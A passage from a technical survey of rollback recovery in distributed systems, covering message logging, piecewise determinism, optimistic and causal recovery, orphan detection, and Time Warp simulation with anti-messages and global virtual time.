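In Tamir and Séquin's design, the system holds print and tape-write requests in temporary files on disk. When the next checkpoint is complete, it moves them to a queue that it never rolls back, then carries them out. It records which requests it has carried out, so that a later rollback doesn't cause a page to be printed twice. It also keeps each saved input until a checkpoint covers its use. The system doesn't need these precautions with another computer that can commit and roll back together with it, and the two can exchange data at almost any time.

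With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, output that becomes ready at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. The machine could take a checkpoint as soon as output was ready, but each output would then stop all 1,000 processors for up to 19 seconds. Koo and Toueg's method would usually stop fewer processes, but the output would still have to wait for every process involved to save its state. Elnozahy and colleagues conclude that recovery from checkpoints alone is a poor fit for programs that interact frequently with the outside world.

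## 1983 onwards: message logging and replay

Coordinated checkpoints stop the domino effect, but the surviving processes can still lose some work after a failure, and output has to wait for the next checkpoint. With message logging, the surviving processes don't roll back. The system records the messages that each process receives. After a failure, it restarts the failed process from its own latest checkpoint and delivers the same messages again until the process reaches the state it was in when it failed.

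*Publishing* (Powell and Presotto, 1983) describes an early version of message logging and replay, built at Berkeley for an experimental operating system, DEMOS/MP. Powell and Presotto wanted processes to save checkpoints independently and programmers to be able to ignore recovery. On many local networks of the time, any machine could pick up messages meant for another, so their design adds a machine, the recorder, that stores every message in the order in which its receiver takes it. The recorder also keeps the checkpoints, checks for machines that have stopped responding and directs recovery.

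Replay would go wrong if a receiver accepted a message that the recorder had missed. Powell and Presotto proposed ways to make the receiver reject such a message. On a ring network, for example, each message could pass the recorder before reaching its destination, and the recorder could mark any message it was unable to store so that the receiver would ignore it. Their simulations suggested that one recorder could serve at least five multi-user minicomputers.

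They also gave the rule that a checkpoint can restore a process to any later moment, provided the system has saved every message the process received in between. Taking checkpoints more often shortens recovery and lets the recorder delete old messages sooner, but does not affect whether the process can recover.

### Piecewise determinism

Replay depends on the process doing the same thing when it receives the same messages. Elnozahy and colleagues credit Strom and Yemini with stating this assumption in 1985, under the name piecewise determinism. It treats a process's run as a series of intervals. Each interval starts with an unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, and everything else in the interval follows from that event and the state before it. It also assumes that the system can identify every unpredictable event and record enough about each one to repeat it. Sending a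 message is predictable, because it follows from what the process has already received.

In the two-process example, P fails at minute 48 and restarts from its checkpoint at 40. P received its last message at 38, so it has no messages to replay. It runs again from 40, resends its message of minute 42 and reaches the state it was in when it failed. Messages carry sequence numbers, so Q recognises the duplicate and discards it.

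Both processes lost 48 minutes without piecewise determinism, because the restored P might not have sent the same message again. Under piecewise determinism, the message is an orphan only until P resends it, so P repeats eight minutes of work and Q loses none.

### What a determinant holds

A determinant is the record needed to repeat one unpredictable event exactly. In *Message Logging*, Alvisi and Marzullo (1998) define the determinant of a message's receipt as four items: the sender, the number the sender gave the message, the receiver, and the message's position in the receiver's order of receipt. P's message at minute 42 is the fourth that P sent and the fourth that Q received, so its determinant is (P, 4, Q, 4).

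The determinant leaves out the contents of the message. In principle the sender can produce them again by rerunning from its initial state, so saving them only speeds up recovery. But rerunning the senders does not reproduce the order of receipt, which depends on factors such as network delays and program scheduling.

The order in which messages are replayed can change the result. Suppose a process manages an account with a balance of 100 and receives two requests, one to withdraw 80 and one to withdraw 50. If the request for 80 arrives first, the process pays it and refuses the other. If the process then crashes, and the log holds both requests but not their order, the replay may pay 50 and refuse the 80 that the customer has already received.

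### The no-orphans condition

A process may fail before the determinants of its latest events reach stable storage. Alvisi and Marzullo worked out when this can leave orphan processes. For an event *e*, let Depend(*e*) be the set of processes whose state depends on *e*: the one where *e* happened, and any other that *e* has influenced through a chain of messages. Let Log(*e*) be the set of processes that hold a copy of its determinant in memory, and let Stable(*e*) mean that the determinant is in stable storage. The system creates no orphans if, at all times and for every event *e*:

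not Stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*)

Until an event's determinant is in stable storage, every process that depends on the event must hold a copy.

To see why, suppose that a set of processes *C* fails and that the determinant of *e* is not in stable storage. The determinant is lost if every process that held a copy has failed, that is, if Log(*e*) ⊆ *C*. Any surviving process in Depend(*e*) is then an orphan. To avoid orphans, Depend(*e*) must therefore lie inside *C* whenever Log(*e*) does. Any set of processes might fail, so this must hold for every *C*, including *C* = Log(*e*), which gives Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*). The condition is also sufficient. If every dependent process holds a copy, all the copies can be lost only if all the dependent processes have failed, which leaves no orphans.

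Memory can serve as stable storage here too. If at most *f* processes can fail at the same time, a determinant is safe once *f* + 1 processes hold it in memory.

### Recording before acting

Pessimistic logging meets the condition most directly, by making processes wait. In its strictest form, a process writes the determinant of each event to stable storage before the event can affect the program, so no process ever depends on an unrecorded event. A looser form lets the process start work on a new message immediately but holds back everything it sends until the determinant is on stable storage. Until then, only that process depends on the event, and it has its own copy of the determinant.

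Pessimistic logging is named for its assumption that a failure could follow any event, although failures are rare. Optimistic logging does not wait for determinants to be saved and rolls back any orphan processes after a failure, while causal logging attaches the unsaved determinants to outgoing messages.

According to Elnozahy and colleagues, waiting for logging means that a failed process goes back only to its latest checkpoint while the other processes keep running. Each process can delete older checkpoints, along with the determinants of events before the latest checkpoint, and can send output without consulting the others. But the system runs more slowly even when nothing fails, because every message requires a write to stable storage or delays the next send.

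The TARGON/32, a commercial system, used special hardware to avoid disk writes. In *Fault Tolerance Under UNIX*, Borg, Blau and colleagues describe a network of 2 to 16 machines in which each protected process has an inactive backup on another machine. Every message goes to three places at once: the receiver; the receiver's backup, which stores it for possible replay; and the sender's backup, which only adds one to a count of messages sent since the last saved state. The connection between the machines ensures that either all three get the message or none does, and that a process and its backup receive messages in the same order.

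The backup uses the count to avoid sending duplicate messages. If P ran on this system, its backup would have counted one message sent since minute 40. When P failed at minute 48, the backup would take over from the saved state, rerun the work and suppress the first message it would otherwise send, so Q would not receive a second copy.

Auragen, the company that began the design, closed in 1985, and Nixdorf Computer finished the design. Elnozahy and colleagues report that the product did not do well commercially, for unclear reasons. In their draft, they add that all the commercial systems with message logging used pessimistic logging because it makes recovery simpler.

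### Keeping the log with the sender

Zwaenepoel and Johnson (1987), in *Sender-Based Message Logging*, proposed a cheaper place for the record, the memory of the machine that sent the message. If only one process fails, the senders of all the messages it received are still running, and they can send their copies again. Johnson and Zwaenepoel, in *Distributed System Fault Tolerance Using Sender-Based Message Logging*, set out the full procedure. When P sends Q a message, it works as follows:

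1. P copies the message into its own memory and sends it.
2. Q receives the message, gives it the next number in its order of receipt, and returns that number to P.
3. P stores the number with its copy and sends Q an acknowledgement.

Q can process the message in the meantime, but it cannot send new messages or output until it has acknowledgements for every message it has received. By then, the senders hold everything needed to replay Q's run.

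Suppose that Q instead of P fails in the two-process example, at minute 44. Q's latest checkpoint, from minute 35, records three messages received, so the recovery system requests the fourth message onwards from the other processes. P still has the message it sent at minute 42 in memory. Q reruns from minute 35 and resends its message from minute 37, which P discards. Q then receives the message from minute 42 and continues to where it was at minute 44. P keeps working throughout. With checkpoints alone, this failure would have sent both processes back to the start, because P's checkpoint at minute 40 records a message that the restored Q has not yet sent.

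Q received the message at 43, so the number it returned would only just be reaching P when Q failed. If the number never arrived, P would have the message's contents but not its place in the order in which Q received messages. This is harmless because Q could not have sent anything since receiving the message, so that order cannot have affected any other process. The recovery system delivers any unnumbered messages after the numbered ones.

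If P fails instead, it loses both its state and its log. Its checkpoint at minute 40 contains the log up to that point, and P rebuilds the rest during the rerun. When Q receives a duplicate message, it normally returns the number it gave the original. Here, Q's checkpoint at minute 45 already includes the message from minute 42, so Q replies that P does not need to keep a copy.

The method guarantees recovery from only one failure at a time. Suppose Q receives a message from P, uses it to compute a result, and sends the result to a third process, R. P and Q then both fail before saving their states. The only copies of the determinant were in their memories, so the system may be unable to repeat an event that R depends on. Johnson and Zwaenepoel's procedure detects this because each message carries a count of the messages its sender had received, so R's records show that it depends on a later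 state of Q than the logs can restore. Recovery then stops, and the system can warn the user. In a later variant by Strom and colleagues, the sender keeps the message contents and the receiver logs the order, which allows recovery from any number of failures.

Johnson and Zwaenepoel measured the overhead of logging on a network of Sun workstations. A simple request and reply took 1.9 milliseconds with logging and 1.4 without, and most communication operations slowed down by about 25%. Whole programs, which spend much of their time computing, slowed by less than 16% at worst and by about 2% or less in most cases. The overhead is low partly because a process can attach the numbers and acknowledgements to replies it would send anyway.

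Rao, Alvisi and Vin later measured recovery itself in *The Cost of Recovery in Message Logging Protocols*. They ran five NASA benchmark programs, saved checkpoints six minutes apart and made processes fail between checkpoints. Rerunning the lost work took at least 80% of the recovery time, and usually more than 90%. The rerun was often much faster than the original run, because a process replaying messages does not have to wait for them to arrive. P might therefore need less than eight minutes to repeat its eight minutes of work.

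They also found that keeping logs with the senders could slow recovery. In one program, the failed process needed 65 megabytes of logged data, which took about 20 seconds to fetch over the network and would have taken about 5 seconds to read from a local disk.

### Output commit and the cash machine

Logging also shortens the wait before output. Suppose the account process from the earlier example has approved the withdrawal of 80 and must tell a cash machine to pay it. With coordinated checkpoints, output commit would require a new global checkpoint, but with logging it requires only saving the determinants of the events that led to the approval, including the order of the two requests. Pessimistic logging saves these before the process can send anything, so the machine can pay out immediately.

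If the account process crashes a moment later, the rerun takes the requests in the same order and approves the same 80. It also resends the instruction to pay, and a log of what the process received cannot by itself stop the cash machine from paying twice. A count of messages already sent, as in TARGON/32, would prevent the second payment, as would a cash machine that stores the numbers of past requests.

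In 1994, Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel's *On the Use and Implementation of Message Logging* compared delays in releasing output on 16 workstations. Coordinated checkpointing took about 1.3 seconds per megabyte of global checkpoint, or more than 45 seconds for a test program with 35 megabytes of state. Manetho, a causal logging system, took 0.05 seconds regardless of program size. The two optimistic systems took about 0.6 seconds with all 16 processes involved, if they saved only the order of the messages and not the contents. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel did not time a pessimistic system, but Elnozahy and colleagues later ranked pessimistic logging the fastest at releasing output.

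When nothing failed, logging slowed programs more than coordinated checkpointing did. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, coordinated checkpoints added 0.3% to the running time of the program that communicated most, while the three logging systems added between 2.8% and 8.5%. Only a program that sent almost no messages ran equally fast under both methods. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel concluded that preventing the domino effect was no longer a good reason to log messages, since coordinated checkpoints did that with less overhead. The reason to log was fast output, so they recommended logging for programs that often deal with the outside world.

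They also showed that a system can use both methods. If the processes coordinate their checkpoints, none goes back past its latest checkpoint, and the senders can discard almost all their older logged messages. The logs can then stay in memory. In their tests, this combination usually had less overhead than logging with independent checkpoints, and it released output just as quickly.

### Other unpredictable events

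Messages are not the only source of unpredictability. A program also asks the operating system for things, and a recovery system has to decide what to do with each of these system calls during a rerun. Elnozahy and colleagues divide them into three classes:

| Kind of call | Example | While running normally | During a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | Asking which user owns the process | Record nothing | Make the call again |
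| Asks about surroundings that change | Reading the time of day | Record the answer | Supply the recorded answer without making the call |
| Changes the process's surroundings | Allocating memory, creating a process | Record the answer | Make the call again and make sure the answer matches |

The second class, which includes the time of day, needs a record because a rerun may get a different value. If a process sent a message because it was before noon, then reran after noon and read the clock again, it might not send that message. A language model's reply can also vary from one call to the next, so a recovery system would have to record it too.

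The third class is the hardest. After a restart, the memory that the process allocated no longer exists, so the recorded result is not enough. The system has to allocate the memory again at the same address, because the program may have stored that address elsewhere in its state.

Interrupts can arrive between any two instructions, so the system must also record exactly when each one came, which it can do by counting the instructions executed between interrupts. Elnozahy and colleagues cite a study in which this added less than 6% to running time. Programs with several threads that share memory are harder to replay, since the result can depend on which thread reached a value first. A system can record the order in which threads take turns, but this slows access to memory and can produce very large logs. This method also fails if a programming mistake lets one thread skip its turn.

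### Failures that replay repeats

Powell and Presotto limited their method to failures that the system detects before they affect other processes, and that would probably not happen again if the process repeated the same work. Hardware faults and errors caused by a heavy load are usually of this kind. If a program divides by zero whenever it receives a certain message, replaying the message makes it fail again. Powell and Presotto thought that avoiding such a failure means skipping something the process was asked to do, and that a general recovery system should not decide to do that.

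Logging therefore does little for the pricing agent that misread a currency. In an exact replay, the agent would receive the same quotes, misread the currency again, and send the same price of 40 dollars. The supervisor needs the agent to behave differently the second time, but different behavior still leaves the ordering agent an orphan.

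## 1985 to 1998: optimistic recovery and finding the orphans

Pessimistic logging never creates an orphan, but processes have to wait for storage. In 1985, Strom and Yemini of IBM proposed removing this wait. In their method, a process handles each message as it arrives and sends messages immediately, while the system writes the log in the background, often several messages at a time. If a process fails before its latest events are logged, it loses them. Any process that depends on those events becomes an orphan, and the system has to find it and roll it back.

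Optimistic recovery relies on failures being rare enough that occasional repairs add less overhead than constant waiting. Alvisi and Marzullo observe that pessimistic and optimistic designers both assume a determinant stays unsaved only briefly. Pessimistic designers conclude that waiting adds little overhead, while optimistic designers conclude that orphans will almost never arise, so even a little overhead is not worthwhile.

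According to the patent on the method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a crash loses the order in which the receiver took its latest messages. The contents of the messages usually survive, because each sender keeps a copy of its message until the receiver confirms that the message is in the log.

### Direct and transitive tracking

To find the orphans, the system must know which processes depend on the lost events. Johnson and Zwaenepoel number a process's intervals by counting the messages it has received, so a process that has received three messages is in interval 3. Every message carries the number of the interval its sender was in when it sent the message.

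With direct tracking, a message carries only the sender's current interval number. The receiver stores the highest number it has received from each sender, which is enough because each interval of a process depends on all its earlier ones. With transitive tracking, a message carries a dependency vector with one entry per process. The receiver compares this vector with its own and keeps the larger value of each entry, so it also records processes that influenced it indirectly, through others.

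Suppose P0, P1 and P2 belong to a larger system. P0 has received four messages, P1 six and P2 three, all from processes whose entries the table omits. The entries are in the order P0, P1, P2, and a dash means no dependence.

| Event | P0's vector | P1's vector | P2's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, –, –) | (–, 6, –) | (–, –, 3) |
| P1 receives a message from P2 | (4, –, –) | (–, 7, 3) | (–, –, 3) |
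| P0 receives a message from P1 | (5, 7, 3) | (–, 7, 3) | (–, –, 3) |

P2 now crashes with only its first two messages logged on disk. It restarts from a checkpoint, replays those two and announces that it has recovered to interval 2. P0 and P1 both have an entry of 3 for P2, which is more than 2, so both are orphans, although P0 has never exchanged a message with P2.

Each orphan restores a checkpoint and replays its own messages up to its last interval that does not depend on P2's lost interval 3. P1 returns to interval 6 and P0 to interval 4. They can always get that far because they did not crash and still have their unlogged messages in memory. They lose only the work that depended on P2's interval 3, and their rollbacks cause no others. The same comparison would identify orphans if a person had rolled P2 back on purpose, as the supervisor did with the pricing agent.

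With direct tracking, P0's vector would be (5, 7, –), and P0 could not detect a problem from P2's announcement. The system would have to combine the vectors of all the processes to find that P0 depends on P2 through P1. Elnozahy and colleagues conclude that transitive tracking adds more data to every message but makes recovery and the release of output faster.

### Incarnation numbers

After recovering, P2 receives another message and starts a second interval 3, which may differ completely from the first. Messages sent during the first interval 3 may still be in transit, so the number 3 alone is ambiguous.

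Strom and Yemini therefore label every interval with its position and an incarnation number, which increases each time the process rolls back. The lost interval is number 3 of incarnation 1, and the new one is number 3 of incarnation 2. Intervals 1 and 2 keep their old labels because P2 replayed them exactly. P2 announces that incarnation 2 began after interval 2, so any higher-numbered interval of incarnation 1 no longer exists.

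A receiver that gets a late message from the lost interval can now recognise and discard it. (Time Warp, a simulation system of the same period, cancels such messages by sending anti-messages after them.) If the receiver has already put the message in its queue or log, it removes the message and rebuilds the queue. It has to roll back only if it has processed the message.

Announcements can arrive late. Suppose P0 still depends on P2's lost interval and receives, through P1, a message that depends on P2's new interval 3. Until P2's announcement arrives, P0 cannot determine whether its state is still valid, so in Strom and Yemini's design it may have to wait. Johnson and Zwaenepoel's method uses no incarnation numbers, but all processes must synchronise during recovery to determine which interval numbers are about to be reused.

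### One failure, many rollbacks

Strom and Yemini's design had a worse problem. One failure could make the same process roll back many times, because surviving processes that rolled back also announced their rollbacks.

Suppose this time that P0 fails, and that P2 depends on P0's lost interval in two ways: through a message from P0 itself and through a later message from P1. P1 receives P0's failure announcement, rolls back and announces its own rollback. If P1's announcement reaches P2 before P0's does, P2 rolls back only far enough to undo its receipt of P1's message. P2 still depends on the lost interval through P0's message, so it has to roll back again when P0's announcement arrives.

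A fourth process, P3, can then roll back four times: once for P0's announcement, once for P1's and once for each of P2's two. In general, process *i* can roll back once for P0's announcement and once for every announcement by the processes between them. The totals are

1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 2^(*i*−1)

so P10 could roll back 512 times because of one failure. This is the worst case, and it needs both an unlucky pattern of messages and an unlucky order of arrival.

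The simplest fix is to announce failures but not rollbacks. P2's vector already has an entry for P0, so P0's announcement is enough to identify every interval of P2 that depends on the lost one, directly or through other processes, and P1's announcement is redundant. Each failure then produces one announcement and makes each process roll back at most once. Elnozahy and colleagues also describe attaching the original failure announcement to every rollback announcement it causes, which has the same effect.

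Smith, Johnson and Tygar (1995) gave a more thorough solution in *Completely Asynchronous Optimistic Recovery with Minimal Rollbacks*. They treated recovery as a second computation running alongside the program, with its own dependencies. Each message carries one vector for what the program's state depends on and another for the recoveries its sender has learned of. When P1 notifies P2 of its rollback, the second vector also includes P0's failure, so P2 rolls back far enough the first time.

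Ordinary messages also carry this information, so explicit announcements only speed up its spread. No process has to wait for another to recover. If the network splits in two, the processes on the same side as the failure recover immediately, and the others recover when the connection returns. The drawback is that the vectors grow as rollbacks accumulate. Damani and Garg (1995), in *How to Recover Efficiently and Asynchronously when Optimism Fails*, also eliminated waiting, using a vector clock that survives failures and a history that lets processes detect orphan states and obsolete messages.

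### When output can leave

An optimistic system cannot release output as soon as a process produces it, because the process may turn out to be an orphan. In the patent, each process keeps a log vector that records how far it knows each process's log has reached. The system can release the output once every entry in the log vector is at least as large as the corresponding entry in the output's dependency vector.

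Suppose P0 is about to print a page from interval 5. The page's dependency vector is (5, 7, 3). If the log vector is (5, 7, 2), the page must wait until P2's log reaches interval 3. If P2 crashes during the wait, P0 becomes an orphan, but the page has not left the system. The length of the wait depends on how often processes write their logs and how quickly they notify each other.

A recipient that can cancel work does not need to wait. The patent gives the example of a database, which can start on a request at once but hold the transaction open until the sender confirms it. If the request turns out to be an orphan, the sender has the database abort the transaction, and only the database's work is wasted.

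### The maximum recoverable state

Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved that optimistic recovery always has a single latest state to return to, called the maximum recoverable state. A global state is recoverable if it is consistent and every interval in it is stable. An interval is stable if the system can recreate it from a checkpoint and the logged messages that followed, all held on stable storage. The maximum recoverable state never moves backwards while the system runs, because a new message starts a new interval without changing any old one, and the system keeps the checkpoints and messages that the current maximum needs.

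Their test for consistency arranges the direct dependency vectors in a matrix, one row per process. After P2's crash in the first example, the matrix is:

| | Depends on P0 | Depends on P1 | Depends on P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 7 | – |
| P1 | – | 7 | 3 |
| P2 | – | – | 2 |

The diagonal entries, 5, 7 and 2, are the intervals that P0, P1 and P2 are in. The state is consistent if no number is larger than the diagonal entry in its column. In the last column, P1's 3 is larger than P2's 2, so P1 has to roll back to interval 6. The diagonal entry in the middle column is then 6, and P0's 7 is larger, so P0 has to roll back to interval 4. The processes end up in intervals 4, 6 and 2, as with transitive tracking.

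Johnson and Zwaenepoel's algorithm finds the maximum recoverable state by working forward from the last known one. Whenever an interval becomes stable, the algorithm tries to advance the recoverable state to include it. If the new interval depends on one that is not yet stable, the algorithm puts the new interval on a list and tries again later. A single program does this using only what is on stable storage, so it can restart if it crashes partway through. After a failure, the surviving processes first save their states and unlogged messages, which may advance the maximum recoverable state.

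Unlike the earlier optimistic methods, their algorithm also considers checkpoints when looking for the latest recoverable state. In one of their examples, three processes receive four messages and log only two. One checkpoint makes it unnecessary to log the other two.

The same reasoning explains why P could recover without a log in the two-process example. P and Q always save a checkpoint between receiving a message and sending the next one, so every message they send comes from a stable interval and neither process can become an orphan.

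### Causal logging

Causal logging avoids both the waiting and the orphans. In *Manetho*, Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel had each process attach to its outgoing messages the unsaved determinants that its state depends on. A process that comes to depend on an event therefore receives the record needed to repeat it, as the no-orphans condition requires.

In the first example, P2 has not yet saved the determinant of the third message it received when it sends a message to P1. That message carries the determinant, and P1 passes it to P0 along with the determinant of the seventh message P1 received. After P2 crashes, it collects its determinant from the survivors, gets the contents of the third message from the original sender's memory and repeats interval 3 exactly. P0 and P1 keep all their work. If P1 had crashed too, P0 would still have held both determinants.

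To reduce overhead, a Manetho process adds to each message only the part of the history that the recipient is not known to have, and omits anything already on stable storage. If no more than *f* processes can fail at once, processes can stop sending a determinant once *f* + 1 of them hold it.

Output is easier to release than in an optimistic system. Before printing, P0 writes the determinants it already holds to stable storage, without asking P1 or P2 to save anything. Recovery is harder. A restarting process takes a new incarnation number, asks all the other processes for their records, merges them and then replays. Meanwhile, the others must reject any message that depends on an event of the failed process later than those they reported. Otherwise, a survivor could depend on an event that recovery will not restore.

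Preventing orphans does not always make recovery faster. When Rao and colleagues made one process fail, causal logging and pessimistic logging with messages kept at the senders recovered faster than optimistic logging. When two or three out of four processes failed together, optimistic logging could be faster, even though it had to roll back orphans, because it read its messages from disk. They had modified the optimistic system to announce failures before replay began, so that orphans could recover at the same time as the failed processes. They then designed hybrid methods that create no orphans and came within 2% of causal logging's speed when nothing failed, and within 2% of the recovery speed of logging at the receiver.

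### Speculation in cloud services

Today, durable execution systems such as Temporal and Azure Durable Functions save a cloud program's progress as it runs, so that after a failure it continues from where it stopped. They usually have to write to storage often and wait for each write to finish, which is the delay that Strom and Yemini wanted to remove.

*Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (Li, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) presents libDSE, a library that lets services continue before their progress is saved. It reduced the time from request to result by up to a factor of ten compared with current durable execution systems, and added little overhead. Programs that spend most of their time computing gain less, because they have less waiting to remove.

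Strom and Yemini wanted recovery to be invisible to programs. Li and colleagues instead require developers to write their services using messages, lightweight threads and blocks of code that run completely or not at all. These restrictions let the library change how a program executes without breaking it. Li and colleagues were still able to build key-value stores, event brokers, write-ahead logs and fault-tolerant workflows.

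## 1985 onwards: Time Warp and anti-messages

Optimistic recovery assumes that failures are rare and rolls processes back after one occurs. A Time Warp simulation routinely rolls processes back without any failure, to keep their events in the right order.

A discrete event simulation models a system as a series of events, such as planes landing, each with a time stamp in simulated time. On one processor, the program repeatedly takes the earliest event from a list, updates the model, and adds any events that follow from it. To make the simulation run faster, designers divide the model among many processes, for instance one per airport, which send each other events as messages. Richard Fujimoto, a simulation researcher at Georgia Tech, points out that the parallel run gives exactly the same results as the sequential one if each process handles its events in time-stamp order.

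But messages don't arrive in that order. A process with an event for 14:00 may still receive one for 13:50. Conservative systems wait until no earlier event can arrive. As Mazzucchi (2026) explains in *Grid Checkpointing*, this works well only if the model guarantees a minimum delay, called lookahead, between an event and the events it causes. If no flight takes less than 40 minutes, an airport can safely run up to 40 minutes ahead of the slowest one. With little or no lookahead, the processors spend much of their time waiting.

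Jefferson and Sowizral proposed in *Fast Concurrent Simulation Using the Time Warp Mechanism, Part I* (1982) that processes should not wait, and Jefferson's *Virtual Time* (1985) gave the full design. Each process handles the messages it has in time-stamp order, assuming that no message with an earlier time stamp will arrive. If one does, the process rolls back and redoes its work.

### The three queues

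Every message carries the names of its sender and receiver, a send time and a receive time. The send time is the sender's simulated time when it sent the message, and the receive time is when the event happens at the receiver. The receive time must be later than the send time. Each process has its own clock, which shows the time stamp of the event it is handling, and keeps three queues:

- The input queue holds the messages it has received, in order of receive time, including those it has already handled.
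- The output queue holds an anti-message for each message it has sent. An anti-message is an exact copy with a minus sign in place of a plus.
- The state queue holds saved copies of its state, in the simplest version one for every event.

Whenever a message and its anti-message are in the same queue, the system deletes both.

In Jefferson's example, a process is at time 162 when a message arrives with a receive time of 135. The process then does the following:

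1. It puts the message in its place in the input queue.
2. It restores the latest state it saved before 135, which dates from 119, and discards the later ones.
3. It sends the anti-message for every message it sent from 135 onwards.
4. It handles the late message, then works forward through the input queue again.

The effect of an anti-message depends on whether the original message has arrived and been processed. If the receiver has the original but has not processed it, the two cancel and the receiver continues. If the receiver has already processed the original, it rolls back to just before that point, the two cancel, and the receiver sends anti-messages for the messages it sent after that point. If the anti-message arrives first, it stays in the input queue and cancels the original on arrival. The sender does not need to determine which case applies. In every case, the receiver ends up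 in a state it could have reached if neither message had existed.

### A cascade through three processes

Suppose processes A, B and C simulate three airports, with time in minutes. A runs on a slow processor and has only reached minute 25. B has handled events at 20 and 40, and at 40 it sent C a plane due at 55. C has handled events at 50 and 55, and at 55 it sent A a plane due at 70. A now sends B a plane due at 30.

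| What arrives | Receiver's clock | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Plane due at B at 30 | 40 | B restores its state from after minute 20, sends C an anti-message for the plane due at 55, and handles the landing at 30 |
| Anti-message for the plane due at C at 55 | 55 | C restores its state from after minute 50 and sends A an anti-message for the plane due at 70 |
| Anti-message for the plane due at A at 70 | 25 | A deletes the message and its anti-message, and loses no work |
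| New message for C, after B handles minute 40 again with a busier runway: plane due at 58 | 50 | C handles the landing at 58 and sends A a plane due at 73 |

The cascade moves forward in simulated time, from 30 to 55 to 70. Every cascade does this, because a process that rolls back to time *t* cancels only messages it sent at *t* or later, and all of these have receive times after *t*. Any rollback these cancellations cause therefore goes back less far. Jefferson concludes that the domino effect cannot occur. At worst, every process goes back to the time stamp of the original late message.

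P and Q, in the two-process example, had no such protection. Q needed to undo receiving a message at minute 43, but its latest usable checkpoint was from minute 35, so it also undid a message it had sent at minute 37. A Time Warp process can return to exactly the point it needs, even if it doesn't save its state after every event. In that case, it restores an earlier copy and reruns the events in between from its input queue, which serves as a message log, without sending their messages again. The rerun is exact because Jefferson requires every event to be deterministic.

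### Global virtual time

A process can't keep its queues forever, and at some point the simulation has to print a result. The system therefore needs to know how far back a rollback can still reach. Global virtual time is the minimum of all the processes' clocks and the receive times of all messages in transit. (Jefferson's 1985 definition uses send times for messages, because in that design a process short of memory can return a message to its sender and make the sender roll back.)

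In the example, while A's message is on its way to B, the clocks show 25, 40 and 55 and the message is due at 30, so global virtual time is 25. If A reaches minute 45 before the message arrives, global virtual time rises to 30, earlier than any of the clocks.

No process can roll back past global virtual time. A process rolls back only when a message or anti-message arrives with a receive time earlier than the process's clock. If the message is already in transit, its receive time is no earlier than global virtual time, by definition. If it has not yet been sent, it will come from a process whose clock is at or after global virtual time, and its receive time will be later still. The same argument applies to everything that happens afterwards, because no rollback takes a clock below global virtual time. Global virtual time therefore never decreases, although individual clocks often do.

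The system can't read every clock at the same instant, so it estimates global virtual time while the processes keep running. Snapshots solve this kind of problem, and Mattern designed one of the snapshot methods described earlier partly for this purpose. Jefferson (2014), in *Parallel Discrete Event Simulation*, explains that the estimate must never be too high, because the system could then make events final that it still has to undo. An estimate that is too low only delays making events final.

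The system holds back output, such as a line to print, until global virtual time passes the receive time of the message that requested it. It also holds back error reports, because a process that has run ahead on wrong information may, for example, divide by zero. The system reports the error only if global virtual time passes the error's virtual time without a rollback undoing it.

Messages with receive times before global virtual time are no longer needed, so the system frees their memory, which Jefferson calls fossil collection. It also deletes all but one of each process's states from before that time. It keeps one because the process may still need to roll back to a point just after global virtual time. With global virtual time at 30, for example, B must keep its state from minute 20.

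Simulated time also makes it easy to save a consistent global checkpoint for crash recovery. The system chooses a time, say 100. Each process saves its state as its clock passes 100, and discards the copy if it later rolls back to before 100. Once global virtual time is past 100, the copies and the messages in transit at time 100 form a valid snapshot. The snapshot contains no orphan messages, because a message received by time 100 must have a send time before 100.

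### Immediate and lazy cancellation

Jefferson's original method, immediate cancellation, sends the anti-messages as soon as a process rolls back. But the rerun may produce some of the same messages. If the extra landing at minute 30 doesn't delay B's departure at 40, B sends C the same plane, due at 55, and C has rolled back unnecessarily.

With lazy cancellation, B holds its anti-messages when it rolls back. It handles minute 30, then minute 40, and compares what it would now send with what it sent before. If the messages match, B sends nothing and the rollback does not affect C. If they differ, B sends the anti-message and the new message.

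Lazy cancellation needs more memory and has to compare messages, but Fujimoto, in *Other Optimistic Mechanisms, Memory Management*, puts the typical improvement in performance at about 10%. When the first message was wrong, the receiver has longer to act on it and pass on the results. *Throttled Lazy Cancellation in Time Warp Parallel Simulation* (2008) identifies this as a cause of further rollbacks, because the anti-messages are sent too late to catch the wrong computation. The better cancellation method depends on how often a rerun reproduces the same messages, which can vary within one simulation. *Virtual Time III, Part 3* presents an algorithm that chooses the method for each message separately.

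### Runaway cascades

Jefferson's argument shows a limit on how far back a process can go, but not on how many rollbacks occur. A process that has run far ahead may have sent many wrong messages, whose receivers have sent more. The anti-messages then have to undo a growing amount of wrong work, while processes that have already rolled back may be running ahead and producing more.

Jefferson argued in 1985 that work lost to rollback wastes no extra time, since a process in a conservative system would have spent that time waiting. This comparison is fair when the process has its own processor. But Time Warp also has to save states and send anti-messages, and a process that runs ahead can interrupt others that were doing useful work. Fujimoto lists this kind of thrashing as one of the main drawbacks of optimistic methods.

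Designers have several ways to limit how far ahead processes run:

- With a moving window, processes handle only events within a set distance of the slowest process.
- In risk-free execution, processes run ahead but hold their messages until they are certain to be correct. No other process ever receives a wrong message, so the system needs no anti-messages, but receivers wait longer for their work.
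- Breathing Time Warp alternates between sending messages freely and holding them back. *The Design and Analysis of Virtual Network Configuration* explains the reasoning, which is that events close to global virtual time are less likely to cause rollbacks than those far beyond it.
- Artificial rollback, which starts when memory runs out, sends the process furthest ahead back to the time of the next furthest. If this frees too little memory, both go back to the time of the third, and so on.

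Jefferson (1990), in *Virtual Time II*, addressed the memory problem by cancelling messages and states so far in the future that their memory was more useful for other things. Limits on how far a process may run ahead all involve a compromise, because a process held back too tightly wastes time waiting, as in a conservative system.

Jefferson and Barnes (2017), in *Virtual Time III*, proposed combining conservative and optimistic synchronization. As long as lookahead guarantees that no earlier message can arrive, a process runs without saving anything for rollback. When the guarantee runs out, the process continues optimistically instead of waiting. They had not yet built such a simulator.

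### Reverse computation

Many simulated events take very little computing, so saving a state for each one can take longer than the event itself. In *Efficient Optimistic Parallel Simulations Using Reverse Computation* (1999), Carothers, Perumalla and Fujimoto proposed running the events backwards instead.

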